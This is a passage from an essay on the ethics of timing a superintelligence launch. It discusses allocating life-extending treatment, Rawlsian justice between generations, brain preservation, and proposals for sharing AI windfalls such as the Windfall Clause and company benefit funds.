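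Harris is right that the measure treats an earlier death as worse, which is a moral choice that people can reject. But it doesn't follow, as he also suggests, that the measure would send COVID-19 vaccines to the young, who seldom die of the disease. Suppose an infected 80-year-old has a 5% chance of dying and would otherwise live ten years, while a 20-year-old has a one-in-10,000 chance and would otherwise live 65. The expected loss is half a year for the 80-year-old and about two days for the 20-year-old, so the 80-year-old comes first under either approach.

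*Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* modelled the distribution of two billion doses in 2021 and found that sharing them among countries by population was both efficient and equitable. A simple rule that does almost as well as a complicated one has an advantage, because governments can check it and have less to argue about.

That finding may not carry over to a drug against ageing, because such a drug doesn't stop an infection from spreading. Sharing the drug by number of deaths would favour Europe, whose people are older than Africa's. Sharing it by years of life lost would shift doses towards Africa, where people die younger, and sharing it by population would fall somewhere in between. An agency that hasn't chosen one of these rules in advance will have to do so while people on both continents are dying.

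### When the treatment has no natural limit

All these rules assume that treated patients will die at roughly the ages people do now. Bostrom's launch models instead assume that anyone who gets the treatment can expect another 1,400 years, whatever their age. In the clinic example, the 75-year-old would then gain 1,399 years, the 20-year-old 1,395 and the 10-year-old 1,380. The person nearest death always gains the most, so treating whoever gains the most years is the same as treating whoever has the fewest years left without treatment. The differences are also so small that the order of treatment matters much less than whether everyone lives long enough to get it.

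A fair innings becomes hard to define when lifespans change. Tsuchiya observes that thresholds of 75 to 80 are probably based on the typical age of death in rich countries, and that a society where half the people died before 50 would choose a lower one. Persad and colleagues likewise accept that a complete life may be longer in some societies than in others. Bostrom notes that if living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* (2008) concludes that once medicine can hold back ageing, the argument can no longer justify refusing care to people who have outlived the normal span.

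How soon the threshold moves depends on whether it is based on the mean or the median lifespan. Suppose one person in ten gets the treatment at 75 and lives another 1,400 years, while everyone else dies at 75. The mean lifespan rises to 215 years, so all the untreated people fall far short of a fair innings and the rule can't be used to choose between them. The median stays at 75 until half the population has been treated. A scheme that uses a fair innings should therefore fix the number of years before treatment begins.

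Being treated first also brings a longer-lasting advantage if the treatment stops ageing. Someone who gets an ordinary drug first may live ten years longer than a neighbour, but someone who stops ageing could keep a house, a fortune or a seat on a board for centuries, while people who died during the shortage get nothing. The choice becomes harder if patients need a new dose every 20 years, because the clinic must then either keep treating the same people and turn newcomers away, or let healthy patients of 95 start to age again so that others get a turn.

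Williams asked old people to give way voluntarily. *One and done?*, a paper on repeated access to scarce treatments, quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly", especially those who have been healthy all their lives. This was a reasonable request when giving way might shorten a life by a few years, but few people are likely to agree if it means giving up a thousand years.

Some evidence suggests that the public sees less value in very long lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey of 198 British people who chose between imaginary worlds. About 69% preferred 2 million people living to 100 over 64 million living to 75. When the longer lives lasted 200 years, only 52% preferred fewer people with longer lives. But the sample was small, and the question was about future populations. Respondents might answer differently if someone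 already alive would die without the treatment.

For a treatment of this kind, the best policy is probably to reserve doses for people who would die before the next delivery, give priority to the young among them if there aren't enough, and draw lots between patients of similar age. Planners should put most of their effort into ending the shortage sooner, because no order of treatment can compensate someone who dies at 76 while others live for centuries.

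### Whether priority for the worse off favours an earlier launch

Bostrom applies the same rules to when superintelligence should be launched. He argues that prioritarians should usually want an earlier launch than people who count everyone's interests equally, because those who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick may also die before the odds of success improve.

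The size of the effect depends on who counts as worse off. In the earlier launch example, the risk starts at 50% and falls at a continuous 10% a year. If half the population expects to live another ten years and the other half another 65, with constant death rates as in Bostrom's models, the first group would do best to launch within a month and the second after nearly 14 years. If everyone counts equally, the best time to launch is after about 4.2 years. Doubling the weight of those with ten years left brings this forward to 2.2 years, and doubling the weight of the others instead delays it to 7.1.

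Giving priority to the worse off clearly favours an earlier launch if the worse off are the people with the fewest years left to live. According to Bostrom, the same is true in rich countries if the worse off are the people with the shortest total lifespans. People of around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans there, because children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries the answer is unclear because so many babies die.

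Counting years already lived favors a later launch, because it gives more weight to the young. Bostrom thinks this might not be enough to justify a delay, since the poor and the sick would still benefit from an earlier launch. The full cup view, on which years after 70 are worth little, reverses his conclusion more decisively. On this view, the old have little left to gain or lose, but the young could lose most of a normal life. A 10-year-old who already expects to reach 75 would gain almost nothing from living longer, so only a much better quality of life could justify the risk.

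Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the poor favours an earlier launch. People in poor countries are younger on average, but they have fewer years left to live than people in rich ones. This argument works only if the treatment reaches poor countries. If the treatment arrived there as slowly as COVID-19 vaccines did, giving priority to the poor would be a reason to wait until someone had arranged to supply them.

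## Judging what later beneficiaries owe to those who died before them

None of the rules for sharing scarce doses helps a patient who dies before the first dose exists. In the basic example, 77 of the original 1,000 people die of ordinary causes during the ten years before the cancer cure arrives. If the cure then gives the survivors a total of 5,000 extra years of life, that may well exceed the years the 77 lost, but the 77 receive none of it. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century, usually about history as a whole, over whether a good outcome for later people can make up for what earlier people went through.

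### The building and the dance floor

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant compared progress to the construction of a building. He found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will have the luck to live in the building.

Kant thought this was unavoidable. People learn to reason through trial and instruction, and one person would have to live "excessively long" to learn it fully, so each generation has to pass on what it knows. This explains why the builders never move in, but not why that is fair to them. The explanation also depends on lives being short. If people could live for another 1,400 years, as Bostrom's launch models assume, builders who survived until completion could enjoy the building for centuries. Only those who died before then would miss it, and they would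 lose far more than any earlier generation did.

Alexander Herzen, a Russian writer in exile, made the best-known protest in *From the Other Shore*, which he wrote after the revolutions of 1848 failed. A speaker in the book asks whether we want to condemn everyone alive to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Caryatids are columns carved as women. Isaiah Berlin, in an essay for The New York Review of Books, reads the book as an attack on people who excuse the slaughter of thousands today by promising happiness to millions later. On this reading, Herzen objects partly because the suffering is certain, but we know too little about the future to be sure the happiness will follow.

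Berlin may have made Herzen sound more liberal than he was. *The Invisible Future* (2025), a blog essay, points out that the line about caryatids belongs to a character in a dialogue. The same character foresees a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty die together, and seems untroubled by it. He thinks each generation has its own value, so it doesn't need to gain anything from the world that replaces it. Togawa's *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, a Japanese study of the book, also warns against identifying its speakers with Herzen or his friends. The idea that every generation matters for its own sake can therefore lead someone either to refuse to sacrifice anyone for the future or to accept that a generation will perish without reward.

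Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880) contains a more extreme refusal. Ivan Karamazov asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world in which everyone ends up happy if it required the torture of one small child. Alyosha says no. Ivan grants that a final harmony may come, but he hands back his ticket to it because he doesn't want his sufferings to be manure for someone else's happiness. He wants to see justice himself, and to rise again if he is dead by then, since it would be too unfair if everything happened without him.

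Only some of the people who die before an AI cure arrives are in the position of the caryatids. Someone who dies of cancer in year 9 because nobody has yet found the cure has had terrible luck, but nobody has used that person to support others. A bystander who dies in an accident at a laboratory racing to find the cure does bear a burden for the people who later enjoy it, and so does a patient who dies because a government postponed a launch to make it safer for everyone else. The protests of Herzen and Ivan apply to the bystander and to the patient who had to wait, but only weakly to the person who died before the cure was found.

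The phrase "chronological unfairness" goes back to Herzen. The philosopher John Rawls found it in another of Berlin's essays. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains it as the complaint that people who live later profit from their predecessors' labour without bearing the same burdens. He considers this complaint natural but misplaced. Since nobody can change the fact that economic benefits flow only forwards in time, only the way institutions deal with that fact can be just or unjust.

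Rawls's reply works well for Romans who died for lack of penicillin. It works less well for people who die while a company or government decides when to launch a superintelligence, because the launch date is a choice rather than a fact of nature.

### Just savings and the first generation

Rawls proposes a "just savings principle" to settle how much each generation should set aside for the next. He imagines people who have to agree on rules without knowing their place in society, including which generation they belong to. They might think of themselves as parents and compare what they would set aside for their children with what they would feel entitled to from their own parents.

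The result is a different savings rate for each stage of a society's development. A poor society saves little, because saving is harder on poor people, and a richer one saves more. Once just institutions are secure, people have to maintain them but no longer need to add to their savings. Savings include knowledge, culture and skills as well as factories, so a method for making a vaccine counts.

Rawls thinks we shouldn't simply add up everyone's happiness, because a long and populous future could then justify almost any sacrifice today. Poor generations would have to go without so that much richer ones could benefit, and people who might turn out to belong to a poor generation wouldn't agree to that.

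Under Rawls's just savings principle, almost every generation both gives and receives. Suppose each generation hands on goods worth 10 units. The second generation receives 10 and gives 10, and so does the third, but the first gives 10 and receives nothing. Increasing the later gifts to 50 wouldn't help the first generation, because they all go to people who live after it. Rawls accepts that the first generation may not gain. He applies his rule that inequalities should benefit the worst off only among contemporaries, because later people can't improve the lives of the worst-off people who came before them.

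The person who dies of cancer in year 9 isn't part of a first generation in this sense. They have probably had decades of life thanks to vaccines and antibiotics that earlier people developed and tested, often at some risk. This weakens the complaint about ordinary medical progress, in which each generation misses the next few treatments but enjoys all the previous ones. It weakens the complaint much less if the next treatment stops ageing, because people who had gained perhaps 30 years from their predecessors would then miss out on more than a thousand.

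Rawls had trouble explaining why anyone in his imaginary meeting would agree to save for later generations. The participants all belong to the same generation, although they don't know which one. Brandstedt (2016) explains in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* that earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the participants decide can change that, so it seems rational for them to keep everything.

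Rawls at first assumed that the people choosing principles of justice in the original position care about their descendants. Hubin (1976) argues in *Justice and Future Generations* that this concern could lead them to save only for the next generation or two, which would not preserve natural resources that have to last for centuries. For the same reason, they might not guard against a danger from AI that was likely to appear only after their grandchildren had died.

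*The role of previous generations in the just savings principle* (Pontin, 2019) describes how Rawls later revised his principle so that people must choose a savings rate they would want all previous generations to have followed as well. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected to this revision. He thought it absurd to call our relations with dead people just or unjust, because we can't make them better off than they were. Pontin replies that we at least know who past people were and what they left us, while future people are uncertain and may never exist. If our predecessors wasted what they should have saved, we can infer that we have to save more.

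People who receive AI medicine would therefore meet their debt to their predecessors by passing on the knowledge, the factories and the trained staff to their successors. The principle also applies to the decision to launch. Rawls says that justice doesn't require early generations to save just so that later ones can be richer. On that basis, people today must avoid wrecking the institutions their successors will need, which is a strong reason not to risk extinction. But justice wouldn't oblige them to die sooner just so that later people, who would already be secure, could live for centuries.

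### Why one person's gain does not repay another

Rawls also rejects an assumption that makes the 5,000 extra years look like compensation. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that society's good is made up of the good of many people, just as one person's good is made up of the good of many moments. Rawls answers that principles for a society are not an extension of those one person would use to plan a life. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

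Suppose a woman goes through six months of harsh chemotherapy at 40 and then lives to 80. The six months were bad, but she is the one who enjoys the forty years they made possible. Suppose instead that she dies at 41, and her doctors learn enough from her case to save another woman, who lives to 80. The second woman's extra years are worth just as much as the first woman's would have been, but they don't compensate the first woman, who went through the chemotherapy and died soon after.

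Ivan Karamazov makes a similar point about forgiveness. He says a mother may forgive the man who had her child killed for her own suffering, but has no right to forgive him for the child's. Likewise, people who are cured in year 10 can't declare on behalf of the 77 that the wait was worth it.

Rawls thinks that setting one person's losses against another's gains is even harder to justify between generations than among contemporaries. One good reason is that a government can tax living winners to pay living losers. When a new airport ruins someone's sleep, for example, the passengers can pay for better windows, but nobody can compensate a person who died in year 9.

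Gains to later people can sometimes justify a loss. Otherwise nobody could justify building a hospital, since construction workers sometimes die and the patients are other people. But the separateness of persons rules out the claim that everyone has benefited, and we still have to ask whether we could justify the policy to those who lost by it.

We can sometimes justify a policy to people who died under it, because it improved their chances at the time. For example, if the risk starts at 20%, the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes prevents many more expected deaths than occur during it. Before the wait begins, a typical healthy person is more likely to survive with it than without it. If that person then dies in a car crash on day 60, the others can truthfully say they chose the policy that gave everyone in that position the best chance. They can't say this to a patient whose doctors expect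 death within two months. That patient is made worse off for other people's benefit, and has a claim to good care, experimental drugs or anything else that might help, while there is still time to provide it.

### Whether a rising history is better than a falling one

Some philosophers have argued that a bad beginning followed by a good ending is worth more than the sum of the two. In his lectures on ethics, the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano compared a process that goes from bad to good with one that goes from good to bad. He thought we rightly prefer the one that improves, even if both contain the same total good. He called this the *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress.

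The philosopher David Velleman applied a related idea to human lives in the essay *Well-Being and Time* (1991). One life begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful old age. Another begins well and steadily gets worse. Even if both contain the same amount of moment-to-moment well-being, most people would rather have the life that improves.

Velleman doesn't think order alone explains this, because later events can change what earlier ones meant. He compares two people who each spend ten troubled years in a marriage. One leaves and finds happiness with someone else, while the other works through the trouble and ends up happy in the original marriage. The good years follow the bad ones in both cases, but the second person has learned from the bad years and built something on them, so they weren't simply a waste.

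This is a plausible account of a life, but we may prefer improvement partly because we enjoy looking forward to better things and find it painful to remember what we have lost. If the totals already include those feelings, we should not count them twice.

The idea that the order of good and bad periods matters is harder to apply to history than to a single life. Suppose four generations have average well-being of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The total would still be 20 if the order were reversed. In a single life, the same person would have both the 2 and the 8, but in history different people have them, and nobody experiences the improvement from start to finish. Velleman argues that a cow fares well or badly only at particular moments because it can't think about its life as a whole. Humanity seems closer to the cow in this respect, because no single person lives through all of history and cares how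 it goes.

Brentano's version carries over more easily because it concerns processes in general. Someone could hold that the rising history is better even though it is better for nobody. But giving this view much weight leads to strange results. Suppose two generations could each have 5, or the first could have 3 and the second 7. If a rising order is valuable in itself, we have a reason to make the first generation worse off so that the second can be better off by the same amount. A prioritarian would prefer that each have 5, which seems clearly right.

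The point matters when people compare the possible orders of cures and catastrophes. Suppose a cancer cure arrives in year 3 and a catastrophe kills 200 of the 1,000 people in year 10, or the catastrophe comes in year 3 and the cure in year 10. If everything else is the same, the first order is better for nearly everyone, because the 200 victims live up to seven years longer and anyone who gets cancer in the meantime has a treatment. The second order has a happier ending, but that has little or no value apart from who benefits, which depends heavily on the order of events.

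Velleman's point about building on the past still has some force. If a patient volunteers for a drug trial in year 4 and dies, and the data lead to the cure in year 10, that death is connected to the cure, unlike the death of someone who had no part in the research. Whether this connection makes the death any better for the patient depends on whether events after people die can be good or bad for them.

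### Interests that survive death

Barry's remark that we can't make the dead better off is true of their health and happiness, but perhaps not of everything they cared about. A researcher who has spent 30 years on a cancer drug wants patients to recover, not just the confidence that they will. If she dies a year before her colleagues finish the work, she still gets what she wanted, though she never knows it.

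One objection is that a person who died before her work succeeded no longer exists, so the success can't benefit her. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher answered that her interest in its success belongs to the person she was while alive. The later success makes it true that she was working all along on something that would succeed, but it doesn't change her retroactively. Similarly, if the post office loses a letter on Friday, the person who wrote it on Monday was already writing something that nobody would read.

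Whether this gives the dead rights depends on what rights are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes two theories of rights. On the will theory, people have a right only if they can exercise it, by insisting on it or waiving it, so the dead have none. On the interest theory, a right protects some interest of its holder, who needn't be able to enforce it. The dead could therefore have rights if they had interests in what would happen later.

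Hubin treats talk of obligations to the dead as a kind of shorthand. When we say we owe it to dead authors to interpret them fairly, he thinks we have a duty that concerns them but is not owed to them. If we did owe a duty to a dead person, breaking it would wrong that person and nobody else could release us from it, whereas we can more easily set aside a duty that merely concerns her when living people need something.

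The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more limited duty that some philosophers think we owe to past people as well as to our contemporaries. It forbids wilfully destroying the valuable things our predecessors left us, or the practices that let people pursue projects that outlast them. People who could never trust anyone to carry on their work would have less reason to begin it. This argument supports keeping promises to trial volunteers who have died, such as a company's promise to supply a volunteer's town with the drug. It doesn't require anyone to continue every project of the dead, many of which were foolish or cruel.

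Even on the most generous account, finishing the researcher's project doesn't come close to making up for her death. Her colleagues can give her the cure she wanted for other people, but they can't give her back the life she presumably also wanted.

### Paying the heirs

When the dead had a claim that others failed to honour, their heirs may inherit it and receive what their ancestors should have had. An inherited claim doesn't depend on showing that the past injustice made the heirs worse off. That would be hard to show, because many people alive today would never have been born if past injustices hadn't changed who met whom.

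The philosopher George Sher suggests that if a government harms someone and then fails to repair the harm, the failure can be a new wrong against that person's children, who grow up worse off because of it. For example, some children lost a parent because South Africa delayed providing HIV drugs. These children were already alive, so the delay clearly harmed them, and a government that then left them without support would have wronged them a second time.

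Most of the 77 people in the basic example have no such claim to pass on, because the cure didn't exist and so nobody withheld it from them. Their children may need help after losing a parent, but they should get it because of that need, which is just as great for a child whose parent died in an earthquake.

Paying heirs is a good way to settle a debt, but it also does little about chronological unfairness, because the people who died too soon are still no better off. Their heirs are usually alive when the cure arrives, so they already benefit from it. Suppose a patient dies in year 9 and her son receives $50,000 and the cure in year 10. The payment adds to the advantage he already has over her. A patient who dies without children leaves nobody to pay.

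### Fedorov's demand

Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, argued that science should bring back everyone who has ever died. His followers published his writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. He believed that children owed their lives to their parents and should give them life in return. He despised a kind of progress in which each generation enjoys what its ancestors built and feels superior to them. He expected people to recover the scattered particles of their ancestors' bodies, and to settle other planets so that everyone would have somewhere to live.

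Dostoevsky read a summary of these ideas in the late 1870s, shortly before he published *The Brothers Karamazov*, and wrote that he essentially agreed with them. Fedorov's plan would give Ivan what he asks for, since the dead would rise and see the ending for themselves. It would also be real compensation, because the gain would go to the person who suffered the loss.

Collecting a dead person's particles wouldn't be enough to bring them back. A person's memories and character depend on the connections among billions of brain cells, which are lost as the brain decays. A superintelligence might build someone who resembled a medieval farmer, but it couldn't learn from any known record what the farmer remembered or how he thought. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so Fedorov's demand fails for nearly all of the more than 100 billion people who have died. It is stronger for people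 who are about to die, because the information in their brains still exists.

### How brain preservation works

Brain preservation is an attempt to keep that information until medicine can use it. The best-known form is cryonics. After a doctor declares death, a team cools the body and replaces much of the water in the blood vessels and tissues with a kind of antifreeze. At low enough temperatures, the tissue turns into a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals that would tear it apart. Storage in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, stops almost all chemical change.

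Another method begins by pumping a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place within minutes. This preserves fine structure very well, but it kills the cells, and nobody knows how to reverse it. Future doctors would need to repair the brain molecule by molecule or read its structure and recreate the mind in a computer.

Animal studies provide good evidence that brain structure can be preserved. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy combined fixation with cold storage in rabbit and pig brains. Electron microscope images showed well-preserved connections between cells. The method later won two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, a group that promotes such research.

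Evidence that frozen tissue can work again comes from smaller samples. Researchers have trained tiny worms to respond to a smell, stored them at very low temperatures and found that they still responded after thawing. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that it had stored for up to 100 days, and the kidneys kept the recipients alive. Alexander German and colleagues in Germany have rewarmed deep-frozen slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory. The slices regained electrical activity and could still strengthen their connections, a process thought to underlie learning. But as of 2026, nobody has revived a whole mammal stored in this way.

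Surgeons sometimes cool patients to about 18 °C and stop their circulation for half an hour during heart operations. Their brains' electrical activity stops, but they usually wake with their memories. This is good evidence that memories don't depend on continuous brain activity, but it doesn't show whether memories would survive antifreeze, fixatives or decades at −196 °C.

Scientists can also map the wiring of small pieces of chemically preserved human brain. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre from a surgery patient, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. A whole brain is over a million times larger. The sample also went into fixative almost immediately, while many cryonics patients lie for hours before preservation begins. After such delays, blocked blood vessels may stop the chemicals from reaching parts of the brain. Cryonics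 organisations have stored several hundred people since 1967, and none has been revived.

### What preservation does to the cost of waiting

If brain preservation works, someone who dies before superintelligence is launched may still benefit from it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore someone from a properly preserved brain. They therefore recommend preservation as a better bet than a rushed launch, even to people who want superintelligence mainly for their own survival. Their argument is reasonable about repair, since immortality and restoration would both require extraordinary control over biology. But intelligence can't recover information that no longer exists, so the argument depends heavily on whether preservation keeps the information needed to restore the person.

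Neuroscientists in a survey gave a median estimate of 40% for the chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. Nobody has tested the procedure through to revival, so these opinions are a weak basis for planning.

The effect on the best launch date is easy to calculate with Bostrom's basic model. Suppose again that the risk from a launch starts at 50% and falls at a continuous 10% a year. Suppose also that a successful launch revives some of the people who died while waiting and gives them the same 1,400 years as everyone else, and that a failed launch destroys the preserved brains too.

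| Chance of revival for someone who dies while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 2.5% | 9.7 years | 19% |
| 25% | 12.7 years | 14% |
| 50% | 17.9 years | 8% |
| 80% | 31.5 years | 2% |

The 25% row depends on everyone getting good preservation and on the doctors being right. If the wait is set back to 9.5 years for comparison, 211 of the 1,000 people would die before the launch, and on average about 43 of them would return. If only one person in ten used preservation, the overall chance would be 2.5% and the best wait would be about three months longer. Only a few thousand people in the world have signed up so far, so preservation now gives almost no reason to wait longer. It would be a strong reason to wait only if it were both reliable and common.

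Cost is one obstacle to preservation. In the mid-2020s the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charged at least $28,000, while Alcor in Arizona charged about $80,000 to preserve a head and $220,000 for a whole body. Many customers pay through life insurance. At $28,000 each, preserving everyone who dies in a year, roughly 62 million people, would cost about $1.7 trillion. Larger facilities might be much cheaper per person, and chemically fixed brains might not need such cold storage. But if the price stayed near today's level, preservation would let rich people share in the late gains while excluding poor people.

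### Identity and the need for lasting institutions

A revived patient might not be the same person who died. If doctors repaired the original brain, most people would probably accept that the patient had survived, as they do after heart surgery. If engineers scanned the brain, destroyed it and ran a copy on a computer, opinions would differ. Some philosophers think a person survives wherever the right memories and character continue. Others think survival requires the same living body or brain, and point out that engineers could make two copies, which could not both be the original person.

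The patient who died too soon receives a share of the gains only if the copy is the same person. Otherwise, the gains go to a new person who remembers the patient's life, and the patient remains dead. The 1,400 years in the table would then go to someone whose benefit the model was not meant to count. People who are unsure can multiply the chance of technical success by the chance that the result is the same person. For example, a 25% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second give the patient a 12.5% chance of surviving.

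Advanced dementia destroys brain tissue, so a patient who waits for a natural death may have little left to preserve. Preserving the brain earlier would save more of it but would end the patient's life, which most countries forbid.

Preservation also depends on other people for as long as it lasts. In 1979 it emerged that nine bodies had thawed in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, after the man in charge ran out of money. Of the people frozen before 1974, only the first, James Bedford, is still in storage, and his family looked after his body for years. Modern organisations set aside money for long-term care, but that money is no use if there are no suppliers left to buy liquid nitrogen from.

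A small yearly risk adds up over a long wait. If a storage organisation has a 1% chance of failing each year, a patient has an 88% chance of still being in storage after 13 years and a 61% chance after 50. Somebody also has to pay for the revival and look after a person who may have no money, living relatives or useful skills. Preserved patients can't sue, vote or offer anything in return, so they would rely on the same goodwill towards earlier generations that Barry thought had nothing to do with justice.

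## Setting up claims to future gains before anyone knows who will hold them

People alive today are in a stronger position than preserved patients because they can still offer something in return. Nobody yet knows which company or country will end up with the most powerful AI. A company that might lose the race has a reason to promise its rivals a share of its winnings if they promise the same, but it no longer has that reason once it has won.

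### The bargain and its limits

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) argues for agreeing on how to share future gains before anyone knows who will hold them, which would work like insurance. Extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have, so most of them should prefer a secure share to a small chance of everything. The same is probably true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

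Suppose ten countries each have an income of 10, and superintelligence will give one of them another 1,000. Without an agreement, each has a 10% chance of ending up with 1,010 and a 90% chance of staying at 10. If they agree to split the gain equally, each is sure of 110. The average is the same either way. But if every doubling of income is equally valuable to a country, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain income of

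10^0.9 × 1,010^0.1 = 15.9

Each country would therefore do better to accept 6 of the 1,000 than to take its chances. An equal split would give each 100, well above that minimum, so there are many other splits they could all accept.

The room for a deal shrinks as one country pulls ahead. A country with more than a 52% chance of winning would refuse an equal split, and one with a 90% chance would want at least 627 of the 1,000. The others could still agree to that, since about 41 would be left for each of them. But a country that was certain to win would have no selfish reason to share anything. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal when no country is that far ahead. If two countries each believe they have a 90% chance, together they will demand at least 1,254, which is more than the 1,000 available.

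The argument also assumes that the parties dislike risk, which is probably truer of families than of AI companies. Some founders like taking risks, and an investor who owns shares in every AI company will own part of whichever one wins anyway.

People with no chance of winning have nothing to trade, so Bostrom and colleagues need a different argument for including them. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would face the same danger from superintelligence as everyone else, so fairness requires that she get some of the benefit if it goes well. More generally, they think policymakers should consider compensating people for running a risk, especially when nobody could fully compensate them for the harm itself because they would be dead or the culprit would have no money.

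Sharing could also become very cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would give everyone $40,000 a year. A very rich country might be able to end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its income. Whether it gives anything at all would then matter most, and an early promise of even a tiny share could determine whether it does.

The main promises and proposals differ in who would owe what to whom:

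| Instrument | Who owes | What triggers payment | Who receives | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Yearly profit above 0.1% of world output | Humanity broadly, through distributors still to be chosen | Courts, under a contract |
| US Public Wealth Fund (proposed) | Companies that donate shares | Returns on the fund's investments | American citizens | Depends on the law that creates it |
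| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | The company's own decision | Charities or groups it selects | Mainly Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | The foundation's own decision | Recipients of its grants | State attorneys general, who supervise charities |
| Benefit-sharing treaty (proposed) | Member states | Joining and keeping the rules | Other members | Members, by restricting trade |
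| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Manufacturers that take part | A pandemic emergency | Countries, through WHO | Still under negotiation |

### The Windfall Clause

A company that signs the Windfall Clause promises to give away part of any profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could have produced it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose rates that rise like those of an income tax. The brackets depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

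| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | None |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company keeps about 90% of its profit. Even in the top bracket it would keep half of each extra dollar, so it would always gain by earning more.

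The promise is cheap for a company that probably won't have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching this profit by 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year forever. They estimate the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. A discount rate of exactly 10% gives about $1.1 billion, which doesn't change the argument. They also think American directors could legally sign it, because courts judge such a decision by its likely cost at the time. They compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then and turned out to be worth over $5.3 billion.

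This also means the best time to sign may have passed. For a company with a 20% chance of such profits, the expected cost would be 20 times as high, or about $13 billion, even if the profits were still decades away.

Because the brackets apply to each company separately, the clause raises a lot of money only if one company captures most of the gains. Five companies making $1 trillion each would owe $7.3 billion apiece, or $37 billion in total, while one company making $5 trillion would owe $488 billion. A company could also try to lower its bill by splitting itself up, unless the contract counted its parts together. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and accept that the clause probably can't stop a company that is determined to break its word.

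Many people would rather tax the windfall, since a company can't decline to pay a tax and voters have some say over how the money is spent. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax might be better, but point out that persuading a few companies is easier than passing a major tax reform, and that a clause can send money abroad. Most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that a company's home country doesn't have the only legitimate claim to its profits, because workers, users, data and public research in many countries helped produce them. *Position* (2026), a paper on "token taxes", proposes taxing the use of AI so that countries without chips or AI companies can collect revenue too. Such a tax would be more dependable than charity while trade continues, but a country couldn't collect anything from a company that stopped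 serving it.

### Public wealth funds and shares for everyone

A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of citizens and can pay them a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first approached the Trump administration in 2025 about donating shares. Ekonomist's *Sam Altman’ın Washington hamlesi*, a Turkish report based on the Financial Times, puts the possible stake at 5%, worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI wanted Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to contribute too. The talks were at an early stage, and Congress might have to approve the plan.

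That stake comes to about $125 per American, and people in other countries would get nothing. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each American would get about $5 a year. The fund is meant for a future in which AI companies are far more valuable. If OpenAI's value rose a hundredfold, the same stake would pay each American about $500 a year.

Another option is to give people the shares themselves, as Elon Musk recommended when Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its own shares into a fund. A later government would find it harder to divert shares that millions of people already own. But people who can't pay their rent would probably sell them long before the largest gains arrived, so the poorest would be least likely to benefit. A fund prevents early sales but leaves citizens dependent on whoever runs it.

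### Founders' pledges and company foundations

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The company went public soon afterwards, and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* values the stake at about $80 billion, or just under $10 for each person alive. The fund may receive another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%, starting from the initial price of $83 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board decides whether to make each addition. If it makes every one, and each rise counts from the previous one, a hundredfold increase in value would bring 11 additions and a stake of 27%. The public's share would then grow with the company's success, as under the Windfall Clause.

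Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and the company matches employees' donations, sometimes three to one. Together with the fund, these promises cover roughly a fifth of the company. They are large for corporate giving, but the people who might eventually benefit have no say in when or how much they are paid.

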